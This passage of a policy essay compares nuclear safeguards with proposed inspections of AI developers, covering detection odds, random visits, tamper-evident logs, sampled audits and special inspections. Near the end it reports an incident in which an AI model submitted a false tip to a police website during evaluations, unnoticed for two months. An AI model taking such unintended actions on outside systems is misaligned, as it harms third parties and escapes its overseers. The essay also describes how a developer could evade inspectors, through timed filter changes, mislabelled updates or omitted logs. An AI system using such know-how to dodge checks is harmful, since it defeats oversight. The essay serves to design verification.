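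The formula is optimistic because it treats each visit as an independent chance of detection. If a developer has hidden something in a way the inspectors never look for, ten visits may be no more likely to find it than one.

It also assumes that the violation continues until someone finds it. If a violation lasts only ten days and visits are quarterly, the chance that a visit happens during it is 10/90. With a 0.8 probability (p) that a visit detects a violation in progress, the overall chance of detection is about 9%. Short violations are unusual with missiles and plutonium, which take time to move and process, but an AI developer could loosen a filter on Monday and restore it on Friday.

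### One developer's releases

AI inspectors would fall well behind new model releases if they used intervals that suit nuclear plants. In 2025, the last complete calendar year, Anthropic launched seven Claude models on six dates. The table compares those dates with visits at the end of each quarter and a single visit at the end of the year.

| Launch date in 2025 | Model | Days until quarterly visit | Days until yearly visit |
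|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 310 |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 223 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 56 | 148 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 93 |
| 15 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 77 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 |
| **Average** | | **41** | **148** |

Inspectors visiting quarterly would have found at least one new model each time. At the end of September they would have found two, one of them a day old. Inspectors visiting once a year would have found seven, the oldest of which had been available for ten months. Even inspectors visiting at the end of every month would have arrived an average of ten days after a launch.

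The table leaves out changes that did not come with a new model. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude web search, which is similar to the May change in the running example.

Re-checks would also need considerable staff. If a full re-check takes six people four weeks, it uses 120 inspector-days. The 600 days that INFCIRC/153 allows for the plutonium plant would cover five full re-checks, but Anthropic had six launch dates that year. Some launches would need only a reduced re-check, so an agreement should cap inspector-days instead of visits, as the IAEA does. Inspectors could then make a dozen one-day records checks and keep most of their time for the models that had changed most.

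### What replaces the time to make a weapon

The IAEA's inspection intervals depend on a delay between a violation and the danger it creates. Plutonium missing from a store cannot hurt anyone until somebody has made it into a bomb, and inspectors try to arrive before then. Some harms from AI models have no such delay, because a customer can misuse a model on the day of its release.

The delay between getting a model's help and causing harm depends on the kind of misuse. Someone who gets a working program for breaking into a network can use it within hours. Someone who gets help with a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which may take months. If inspectors discover the problem after 41 days, the developer can still withdraw the model and the authorities may have time to act, although users will keep any information they already have.

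For misuse with little or no delay, exposure is a better measure than time alone:

expected successes before a check = harmful attempts per day × share that succeed × days until the check

Suppose people make 20 serious attempts a day to get prohibited help from a new model, and 1% succeed. With the average waits in the table, there would be about 8 successes before a quarterly inspection and 30 before a yearly one. A model with ten times as many users would probably attract more attempts, so it should be inspected earlier even if its abilities are the same. Nobody knows the number of attempts, but developers could estimate it from the requests their filters block.

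Calendar visits frequent enough to bring this figure close to zero would cost too much. A re-check before release can do so if the tests are good enough, but it requires advance notice from the developer. The interval between calendar visits should depend on how much harm an unreported change could do before the next visit.

The IAEA's ranking of materials is useful for AI inspections, even though its conversion times are not. The agency classifies plutonium by what a state could make from it, regardless of what the state intends or how well it guards the material. An AI inspectorate could likewise rank models by what they can do with their filters off, since a developer can remove a filter in minutes. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons. The IAEA uses a similar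 standard when it defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded.

Inspectors might check models in that position every month, models that would need extra training or new tools to become dangerous every quarter, and weaker models every year. Like the IAEA's goals, these intervals would be partly a political choice. If p is 0.8, the formula implies that inspectors visiting monthly would take 37.5 days on average to discover that a developer had secretly removed a filter just after a visit.

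The ranking should also depend on whether the developer can still withdraw the model. Finding a problem early prevents most of the harm if the developer runs the model only on its own servers, but very little if the developer has published the weights.

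## Random inspections and sealed records between visits

A developer that knows the inspection schedule can loosen a filter the day after a visit and restore it before the next one. More frequent visits would reduce this risk but need more staff. Nuclear inspectors use two methods that need fewer staff. They leave seals and recording equipment in place between visits, and they make some visits on dates that the plant's operators cannot predict.

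### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA has more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards and spends about 14,000 days a year in the field. Inspectors would have to measure about 15 significant quantities on each of those days to cover everything once a year. They avoid most of this work through continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that an item has not changed since they last checked it.

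Suppose inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure a container of plutonium and close it with a metal seal on a wire. The inside of the seal has a unique pattern of scratches, which the agency recorded beforehand. If the wire is intact a year later and the scratches match, the inspectors can accept the old measurement. Under the IAEA's 2017 guidance for fuel plants, items may not need a second verification where seals and cameras have preserved continuity. Inspectors sometimes also use a seal to fasten a spent-fuel container to a fixed object, so that nobody has to lift it to examine the underside.

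Cameras cover places where people need to work and seals would get in the way. Some equipment also sends data to the agency, including signals about its own condition, so staff can find out before the next visit that a camera has failed.

When a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to measure the contents again. The break does not prove theft, since a forklift may have snapped the wire. The IAEA's 1985 booklet lists tampered seals, like missing material, among the anomalies that inspectors must follow up, but notes that anomalies generally have innocent causes.

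### Iran since 2021

Measuring nuclear material again works only if the material is still there and nobody has made more of it elsewhere. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings and would release them only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras.

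The agency later concluded that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at declared plants, but they could not know how many others Iran had built in the meantime and put elsewhere.

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. During a surprise visit to Fordow in January 2023, they discovered modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Samples from the plant contained particles of uranium enriched to nearly 84%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%.

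This access ended when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, its most highly enriched stock. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this estimate is for 13 June 2025 and that the agency cannot determine the stock's current size, composition or location. At 60%, that much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

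Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026, they had not seen it for 17 months. They inspected the Bushehr power station in September, but its fuel is only slightly enriched. The agency is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first mentioned in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

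Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November.

The 2021 arrangement shows the risk of letting the host keep the only copy of a record, which it can then withhold in a dispute. AI developers should therefore send their logs to the inspectorate as soon as they make them. A gap in monitoring would still do lasting damage. If inspectors lost contact with a data centre for a month, they could compute the fingerprint of the running model within an hour of returning, but they could not find out whether somebody had copied the weights in the meantime.

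### A sealed mailbox at a fuel plant

Seals suit items that stay in one place, but a fuel plant receives and ships uranium all the time, and an assembly of fuel rods finished on Monday may be packed by Friday. Inspectors who come once a month would never see it. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, describe an alternative that the IAEA tried in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina. The inspectors would check a few items and draw a conclusion about all of them, which is valid only under three conditions:

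- Inspectors must have a chance of selecting any item.
- The operator must declare what each item contains before knowing which ones the inspectors will select.
- The operator must not alter an item after learning that inspectors have selected it.

To meet the second condition, the agency installed a "mailbox", an ordinary desktop computer inside a sealed aluminium box. Every working day, plant staff switched it on and inserted a floppy disk with records of the uranium cylinders they had received and the assemblies they had finished, packed or shipped. The computer dated each entry. Its keyboard was inside the box, so staff could add a correction but could not rewrite an earlier entry. They also faxed the data to Vienna. To meet the first condition, the plant was supposed to keep each new assembly available for seven days, and later for four.

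Inspectors arrived without warning eight times between March and August. They opened the box, copied the new entries and compared them with the plant's own list and with the items in the store. On an average visit the store held about 160 assemblies, of which about 24 were still within their holding period. The inspectors checked about three of those for gamma rays and used a neutron detector to measure about two in more detail.

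The mailbox worked well. It recorded about 2,700 entries in six months. Staff entered about 80% of new assemblies the day after finishing them, and most of the rest were delayed only by a weekend. But about 20% of assemblies stayed for four days or less, and about 40% for seven days or less, because the plant needed to move them on. Inspectors therefore had less chance of seeing these assemblies than the plan assumed. The trial tested whether the procedure was practical, and nobody planted false entries to measure how many inspectors would catch.

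Japan adopted short-notice random inspections (SNRIs) at its fuel plants in the late 1990s. Osabe and Okamura, in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, trace this to governments wanting stronger safeguards after the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea. There was also hope that SNRIs would reduce the number of interim inspections. By 2017, the IAEA described them as typical for checking deliveries at plants that handle natural or low-enriched uranium.

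A mailbox is more convincing if other instruments record the same events. *The “Mailbox” Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes such a system at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Ohio, where the United States diluted highly enriched uranium in 1997 and 1998. Staff entered the weight of each cylinder and the time they connected it. Scales under the cylinders sent their own readings to a sealed IAEA computer, and a sudden change in weight triggered two cameras. To hide a false entry, the operator would also have had to defeat the scales and the cameras.

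### What unpredictable visits add

Suppose visits come at random, one every T days on average, and each has a probability p of finding a breach that is under way. On any given day, the chance that a visit happens and finds the breach is p/T. For a breach lasting L days, this gives

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−pL/T)

With L = 30, T = 90 and p = 0.8, the chance of detection is 23%. If visits came exactly every 90 days, a developer could start the same breach the day after one visit and finish two months before the next, with no risk of detection.

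| Length of breach | Visit every 90 days, breach timed to avoid it | Random visits, one per 90 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0% | 9% |
| 30 days | 0% | 23% |
| 80 days | 0% | 51% |
| 120 days | 80% | 66% |
| 365 days | Over 99% | 96% |

Scheduled visits are better at catching long breaches because random visits sometimes leave long gaps. With these numbers, there is a 14% chance that no inspector comes for six months. An inspectorate should therefore keep some scheduled visits and add random ones, as INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to do.

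A high chance of catching short breaches is expensive. To catch the 30-day breach 90% of the time, inspectors would have to make about 35 random visits a year. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, made a similar calculation for a uranium enrichment plant. In their example, an operator that secretly used a fifth of the plant's capacity would need 19 days to produce a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. The operator would avoid the two weeks of the yearly stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. If r visits fall at random in that period, then

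chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Thirteen visits give slightly better than even odds, which was the agency's goal for low-enriched uranium.

Boyer and colleagues also calculated how long the plant would have to hold its cylinders to give inspectors a reasonable chance of checking them. Six visits a year required a holding time of 32 days, and 18 visits required 11 days. They preferred 10 to 14 visits a year, because a longer wait would burden the operator and more trips would burden the agency.

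Surprise is harder to achieve with AI because a developer can switch models in minutes, and even inspectors who need no visa must get from the front door to the machines. It is easier to require the developer to record what it is running, and to check the record later.

### A mailbox for model updates

Each update could go through the same stages as a fuel assembly at the Westinghouse plant.

**Commitment.** Before anyone uses a new model version, the developer files its fingerprint in a shared log, along with fingerprints of the training data, the code and the weights saved at intervals during training. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if the developer altered an old entry, all the later ones would stop matching the inspectorate's copy. Similar public logs have helped expose wrongly issued website certificates since 2013.

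The developer keeps every version of the model for an agreed time. Storage was the weak point at Westinghouse, where holding an assembly delayed a shipment. A developer can avoid this delay by putting the model into service and keeping a copy for the inspectors. A year of fortnightly updates to a 400-gigabyte model takes up about 10 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk, although the training data and intermediate weights may need far more space.

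Inspectors choose versions at random after the developer has filed them. Two rival governments could each pick a long random number and send the other a cryptographic hash of it. They would then reveal the numbers and use the sum to choose a version, so neither could steer the result.

In a reproduction check, inspectors repeat part of the training to confirm that the declared data and code produce the declared weights. An update at the suggested 1% threshold would use 3 × 10²⁴ operations for the model in the running example. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would need 87 days to repeat all of it. If the developer has saved the weights at 100 equal intervals, inspectors can choose one interval and repeat it in about 21 hours. They start from the weights saved at its beginning and check whether they arrive at those saved at its end, allowing for small rounding differences.

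But partial re-runs also check only a sample of the training. If the developer hid harmful training in one of the 100 intervals, inspectors who repeated five of them would have a 5% chance of choosing the right one. A successful reproduction also shows only that the developer used the declared data, so someone still has to examine the data. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool such re-runs among the unsolved problems.

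**Testing.** Inspectors run a reduced or full re-check on the selected version. They can do this even if the developer has already replaced it, because the fingerprint shows that the stored copy matches the original.

**Service logs.** For each reply to a customer, the developer's servers record which version produced it. Inspectors pick replies at random and run the same prompts through the stored version. If 1% of the logged replies really came from an undeclared model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one reply in 100,000 did, perhaps because a single customer had a special version, the chance would be 0.3%. The developer could also leave those replies out of the log.

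Inspectors need independent evidence to find such omissions. Baker and colleagues propose several sources, including security features inside AI chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes much closer to ready, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their proposals concern projects that use thousands of chips for months, so all the technical methods could miss one unlogged copy of a model on a few servers.

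| Step | What it requires | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Shared log and ordinary servers | Ready |
| Storage | Disks, and a duty to keep training data and intermediate weights | Ready, but costly for the largest training sets |
| Selection | An exchange of random numbers | Ready |
| Reproduction | Data, code and about 1,000 chips that both sides trust | Possible with a cooperative company; trusted clusters for rival states do not exist |
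| Testing | Access to the premises, or machines that both sides trust | Outside testers do it at some companies, by consent |
| Service logs | Stored prompts and replies, with protection for customers' privacy | Samples are feasible; proof that the log is complete is not |

### Auditing a sample of updates

Suppose a developer makes 26 updates in a year and inspectors have time to give five of them a full audit. If one update is bad, the chance that it is among the five is 5/26, or 19%. If three are bad, the chance of choosing at least one is

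1 − (21/26 × 20/25 × 19/24) = 49%

Both figures assume that an audit always recognises a bad update. If it does so only 80% of the time, the 19% falls to 15%. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one bad update, inspectors would have to audit 14 of the 26 if three were bad, and 24 if only one was.

Even a modest chance of detection can deter a company that mainly wants to save money. If skipping the safety work on one update would gain it $10 million, a 19% risk of being caught makes skipping unprofitable once the penalty exceeds about $52 million. A company that skipped the work once a year would have a 47% chance of being caught within three years. Stored versions add to the deterrent because inspectors who find one violation can go back and audit the other 25 versions. Nuclear inspectors can't do this with fuel that has left the plant and gone into a reactor.

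Sampling gives much weaker protection against a single decisive change. One bad update has an 81% chance of not being selected, and a penalty may not deter a government that expects the update to bring a lasting military advantage. An audit may also come too late. If the update gave thousands of people usable help with a pathogen, finding it in the log three months later would help investigators but would not take the information back.

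Inspectors could concentrate on the updates that look most dangerous. Suppose the developer declares that four of the 26 updates added tools or loosened safeguards. Inspectors might audit three of those four and two of the other 22, chosen at random. A bad update among the four would then have a 75% chance of being audited, but the developer could reduce that chance to 9% by labeling the update routine maintenance. Inspectors therefore need some way to detect false labels.

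### Checking every update automatically

One reply to these odds is that software takes little effort to test, so inspectors could check everything instead of sampling. Nuclear safeguards already have something similar. The IAEA's glossary describes a "near real time system" that compares each event an operator declares with readings from the agency's own instruments. If they match, the system can notify the operator that it may take a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut.

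An AI version of arms control inspections could hold back each update until a program had compared the fingerprint of the weights with the log, checked the list of tools and safety filters, and asked the model a few hundred questions. These checks would take hours at most, and an update that failed would not reach customers.

Automatic tests that caught only 30% of bad updates would still be about twice as likely to catch a single bad update as five audits that are each 80% reliable. Using both would raise the chance of detection to about 41%, if their mistakes were unrelated.

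The 30% is an invented figure, and the true figure could be close to zero if the developer knows the questions. The inspectorate would therefore have to draw new questions for each update from a large secret stock. Automatic tests also cannot replace specialists who follow up a half-useful answer, or a trial in which people do laboratory work. Testing declared updates also does not cover models that the developer never declared.

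Random audits would therefore still be useful, partly to find out how often the automatic tests pass updates they should have stopped. This evidence would build up slowly. If five audits in a year found no such mistake, the tests could still be wrong about up to 45% of the updates they pass, with 95% confidence. After 20 clean audits over four years, that upper limit would fall to 14%.

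## Special inspections, when the inspectorate has doubts

A random audit or an automatic test may leave inspectors with a result they cannot explain. Nuclear inspectors on a routine visit can do little about this, because they can only read the accounts and go to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, and the explanation may be in an undeclared building. The IAEA can then request a special inspection, which can include extra visits, extra information or access to other places, but it has very rarely done so.

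### The legal grounds

Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, allows a special inspection after a state has sent a special report. A state must send this report "without delay" if it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, or if the barriers around the material have unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed it.

The agency can also carry out a special inspection if it judges that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job. It does not have to accuse the state of diverting anything. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that this power extends to any place with signs of undeclared nuclear work, as the IAEA recorded in 1992.

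Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency needs the state's agreement to get access to additional places. If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board, which has 35 member governments, and the dispute can then go to three arbitrators. To avoid that delay, the Board can declare an action "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it immediately. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council.

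The agreement sets no period of notice for a special inspection, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). But inspectors can't arrive until the consultations are over, so a state with something to hide can use the talks to gain time.

### Romania and North Korea

Romania itself asked for a special inspection. In April 1992 its government told the IAEA that the previous regime had secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors confirmed that the experiments took place in December 1985 and produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, roughly 1/80,000 of a significant quantity. The Board thanked Romania for coming forward and informed the Security Council without asking it to act. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces the agency's account.

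The new government had little to lose by reporting what its predecessor had done. An AI company might be equally open about a breach by a rival it had just bought, but would find it harder to report its own. An agreement could encourage developers to report their own breaches by promising a lighter penalty to those that come forward first.

In North Korea the doubts came from the inspectors' own measurements. The country declared its nuclear material in May 1992, including plutonium it said it had extracted in a single campaign in 1990. Chemists can test such a claim because the mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and one isotope decays into americium at a known rate, which gives the approximate date of extraction. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither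 the declared history of the fuel nor the leftover waste. The agency told North Korea that it might have more plutonium than it had declared, "grams or kilograms".

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials look briefly at a building under military control at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre. The building appeared to have a single storey, but later information indicated another level underground. The agency asked to return and take samples, and to visit a second site nearby that also seemed connected with nuclear waste. North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the agency had used information from another country. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt, and that it could not ignore outside information when its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

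On 9 February 1993, Director General Hans Blix requested access to both sites under the special inspection procedure. The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May, the Council called on North Korea to comply. The IAEA reported to its members that it had meanwhile offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites.

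North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but never let inspectors into the sites. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the fuel's history. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and the IAEA has never been able to verify that the 1992 declaration was complete. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The measurements exposed a false or incomplete declaration within about three months, but the right of access failed because nobody could enforce it. The Board made its finding 51 days after the formal request. That is quick for diplomacy but would be far too slow for AI, because a developer could delete a model and its logs in an afternoon. An AI agreement should therefore require developers to preserve all weights and records from the moment inspectors ask for a special inspection, before any debate over whether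 the request is justified.

### Syria, and why the agency so rarely asks

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that it and the United States believed was a secret reactor. Syria repeatedly refused the IAEA's requests for more access. In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009) argued that the agency should replace its voluntary requests with a legally binding one, and that the Board should find Syria in non-compliance if it refused that too.

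The United States also urged the agency's next director general, Yukiya Amano, to request a special inspection, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), but he never did. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance anyway. Russia and China voted against the resolution, so the Security Council was unlikely to act on it.

The case remained open until after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the agency about an undeclared site. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods (Al-Monitor, 2026). The agency confirmed that the bombed building had been a reactor under construction, and the Board closed the case on 9 September.

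A special inspection in 2009 might not have achieved this. Syria would probably have refused it, and if it had opened only the bombed site, inspectors might still have missed uranium behind a wall elsewhere. But the request would have forced Syria to choose between granting access and openly refusing before it had several more years to hide the evidence. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026) credits the Board's persistence as well as Syria's new openness. The Board kept the issue open, but the answer came with a change of government, as it had in Romania.

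Even the full disclosure did not establish what the reactor was for. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested that the plutonium might have been meant for North Korea.

The IAEA makes about 3,000 inspections a year, but it is known to have used the special inspection procedure only twice, and only Romania let the inspectors in. The procedure is rarely used partly because states often cooperate without it. The Washington Institute points out that the agency could have used it in South Korea and Libya, but both countries gave the agency all the access it wanted.

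When a state does not cooperate, a formal request is risky. Other governments will see it as an accusation, and a refusal leaves the agency with a confrontation that only the Board and the Security Council can resolve. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2011 that many non-aligned countries no longer trusted the agency's staff on verification, which made a director general's judgment harder to defend. North Korea's threat to leave the treaty was another reason for caution. Each year without a special inspection also makes the next request look more serious.

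### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors a milder way to resolve questions, called "complementary access". They can visit places beyond the usual strategic points to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, or to clear up an inconsistency in its declarations. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), two hours is enough if inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose and want to see a different part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances.

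A request to see the storeroom next door implies little accusation. If the room is empty, the inspector can settle the question the same day without a board vote. But under the protocol, as quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically" check a state's additional declarations. Governments accepted these visits only on condition that inspectors used them selectively.

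The protocol is also voluntary. On 30 June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2025), so inspectors lacked these rights in the other 47. Syria was one of them, and Britain urged it to join the protocol in September 2026 (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

Iran's case shows that such a visit can establish that uranium was present but cannot make a government explain how it got there. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access at three undeclared places, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA later reported that it had been seeking explanations ever since.

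An AI agreement could copy the short notice. Inspectors who were already at a data centre for a records check could ask to see another server within two hours. The duty to preserve records should apply here too, since two hours is long enough to delete a model.

### Triggers for AI

An AI inspectorate would have to decide which events justify an unscheduled check. The table lists five and gives rough guesses about false alarms, because no such inspectorate exists to supply real figures.

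| Trigger | Who sees it first | How often it might be false | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log does not match the register | The inspectorate's software | Nearly always a clerical error | Records check the same day |
| Test scores jump without explanation | Whoever runs the automatic tests | Several chance results a year | Repeat the test with new questions |
| A serious incident | The developer, or the person affected | Rarely invented, but often irrelevant to the finding | Written report, then a re-check of the abilities involved |
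| A whistleblower's report | An employee or contractor | Unknown | A visit to several places, not only the one named |
| A new method draws more from old models | Outside researchers or another developer | Usually real, but may not work on other models | Try it on the most capable models |

Suppose ten developers each send ten notices a day, and one notice in 1,000 doesn't match the logs because it contains a mistake. The inspectorate would receive about 36 false alarms a year. If one more mismatch came from a real violation, about 97% of the alarms would be false. The inspectorate could tolerate this only if each alarm led to a quick records check instead of a full re-check.

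**Jumps in test scores.** On a 400-question test with scores near 20%, a rise of more than 5.5 points happens by chance in about 2.5% of comparisons between equally capable versions. If the ten developers each release 26 updates a year, inspectors would get six or seven false alarms a year. They could raise the threshold to 8.5 points, or keep it at 5.5 and require a second test with new questions to confirm the rise.

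| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a real rise of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| One test, more than 5.5 points | 6.5 | About 70% |
| One test, more than 8.5 points | 0.35 | About 30% |
| Two tests, more than 5.5 points each time | 0.16 | About 50% |

The second test is better than a higher threshold on both counts, and it takes only a few hours if the test is automatic. But half of such rises would still go undetected, so inspectors should use the rule to supplement scheduled re-checks.

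Serious incidents should include events that have not yet hurt anyone. The nuclear rule on changed barriers is a good model. If an intruder has broken into the servers that hold a model's weights, the developer should report the break-in before knowing whether the intruder took a copy.

A whistleblower may know about a hidden model that no log or test would reveal, but may also be mistaken or have a grudge. If the whistleblower names one data centre out of five and inspectors go straight there, the company may guess who talked. Inspectors could visit that one and two others, which takes more time but hides the source better. North Korea objected to inspectors' use of outside information, which is a reason to state in the agreement that they may use it, and to have them look for supporting evidence of their own.

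One new jailbreak or fine-tuning technique could cast doubt on every finding at once. If ten developers each have three models in service, fully re-checking all 30 at 120 inspector-days each would take a staff of 60 a total of 60 working days. Inspectors would have to test only the new method at first, starting with the most capable models, and then fully re-check the models on which it works.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

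An event can trigger a special inspection only if someone reports it. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic disclosed the case that month, along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

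The tip had nothing to do with weapons, but a model had acted on a public website in a way that its developer, Anthropic, did not intend and did not notice at the time. An inspectorate would want to know about that quickly, because the next such action might be an intrusion. It should therefore define reportable events by their kind rather than by the damage they did, since a rule limited to serious harm would not have required Anthropic to report this one.

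The delay also defeated the purpose of an event-driven check, which is to bring inspectors in before their next scheduled visit. Inspectors visiting every quarter would have arrived, on average, 45 days after the tip. If they had read the right logs, they would have found the tip before the report came.

A reporting deadline alone might not have helped much. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't speed up detection, and it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. An AI agreement would also need a deadline for searching the logs. If developers had to review their models' actions on outside systems within seven days and report anything unintended within three more, inspectors would hear of most incidents within ten days instead of sixty.

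Searches miss things, so inspectors should also hear from the people affected. The police had the tip from the start but no reason to think an AI company's test had produced it. If AI agents had been required to identify themselves and their developer in messages to public bodies, the police could have complained the same day. However, a model that works around other restrictions might leave out that information.

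### Automatic triggers or judgment

If every mismatched log leads to a visit, a visit is only weak evidence of a violation. In the example above, only one alarm in about 37 came from a violation, and everyone would know it. If a director instead ordered two special inspections a year and one of them found a violation, each order would suggest a 50% chance of guilt. Governments would resist such orders much more strongly, and a cautious director would stop issuing them, as seems to have happened at the IAEA.

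Automatic triggers are also faster, since nobody has to persuade a board. But a developer who knows the rules can work around them. It can keep each update just under the threshold, although measuring from the last full re-check limits this, or hand risky experiments to a contractor whose incidents fall outside the definition. It could even send inspectors so many harmless errors that they stop taking mismatches seriously, so the agreement should also make an unusually high error rate a trigger.

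Inspectors also need judgment for evidence that no rule anticipates. In North Korea, a formula could have flagged the plutonium samples, but people had to connect them with a building that had a hidden basement. Governments may also reject automatic triggers that lead to long visits, as the protocol's ban on "mechanistic" checking suggests. They would agree more readily to triggers that led only to a records check or a short test, with the inspectorate using its judgment to decide whether to go further.

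Syria's case suggests one exception. The agency's director general had to choose whether to turn voluntary requests into a formal one, and faced the political consequences of that choice. An AI agreement could make this step automatic by requiring the inspectorate to demand a special inspection if a developer refused two requests about the same model within 30 days.

The agreement should also specify what happens if the developer refuses again. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board does not have to prove that any of a state's material is missing before declaring that the agency is unable to verify it. An AI inspectorate could similarly suspend its finding without proving that the model is dangerous. A company that needs the finding to sell its product would then have a strong reason to admit inspectors. A government running its own secret model would lack that incentive, so its rivals would probably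 want the right to request an inspection themselves.

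## Challenge inspections, when another state has doubts

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member that doubts another's compliance demand a challenge inspection, which the accused government may not refuse. In almost thirty years, no government is known to have demanded one.

### From first question to final report

A government with doubts about another is supposed to ask questions first, where possible. It can write to the other government directly and expect an answer within ten days, or it can go through the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-state governing body. Under Article IX of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Council must pass the question on within 24 hours, the other government must answer within ten days, and the Council must forward the answer within another 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting government can ask again, and the Council can have experts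 examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting government can call for a special session of all the members.

A government can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection. It must name the state to be inspected, the airport or border crossing where inspectors will enter, the type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

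The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting against it. It also goes ahead if the Council does nothing. By contrast, a state that objects to an IAEA special inspection can delay it until the Board acts.

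Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the other deadlines, most of which are counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Part X in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The director-general acknowledges it |
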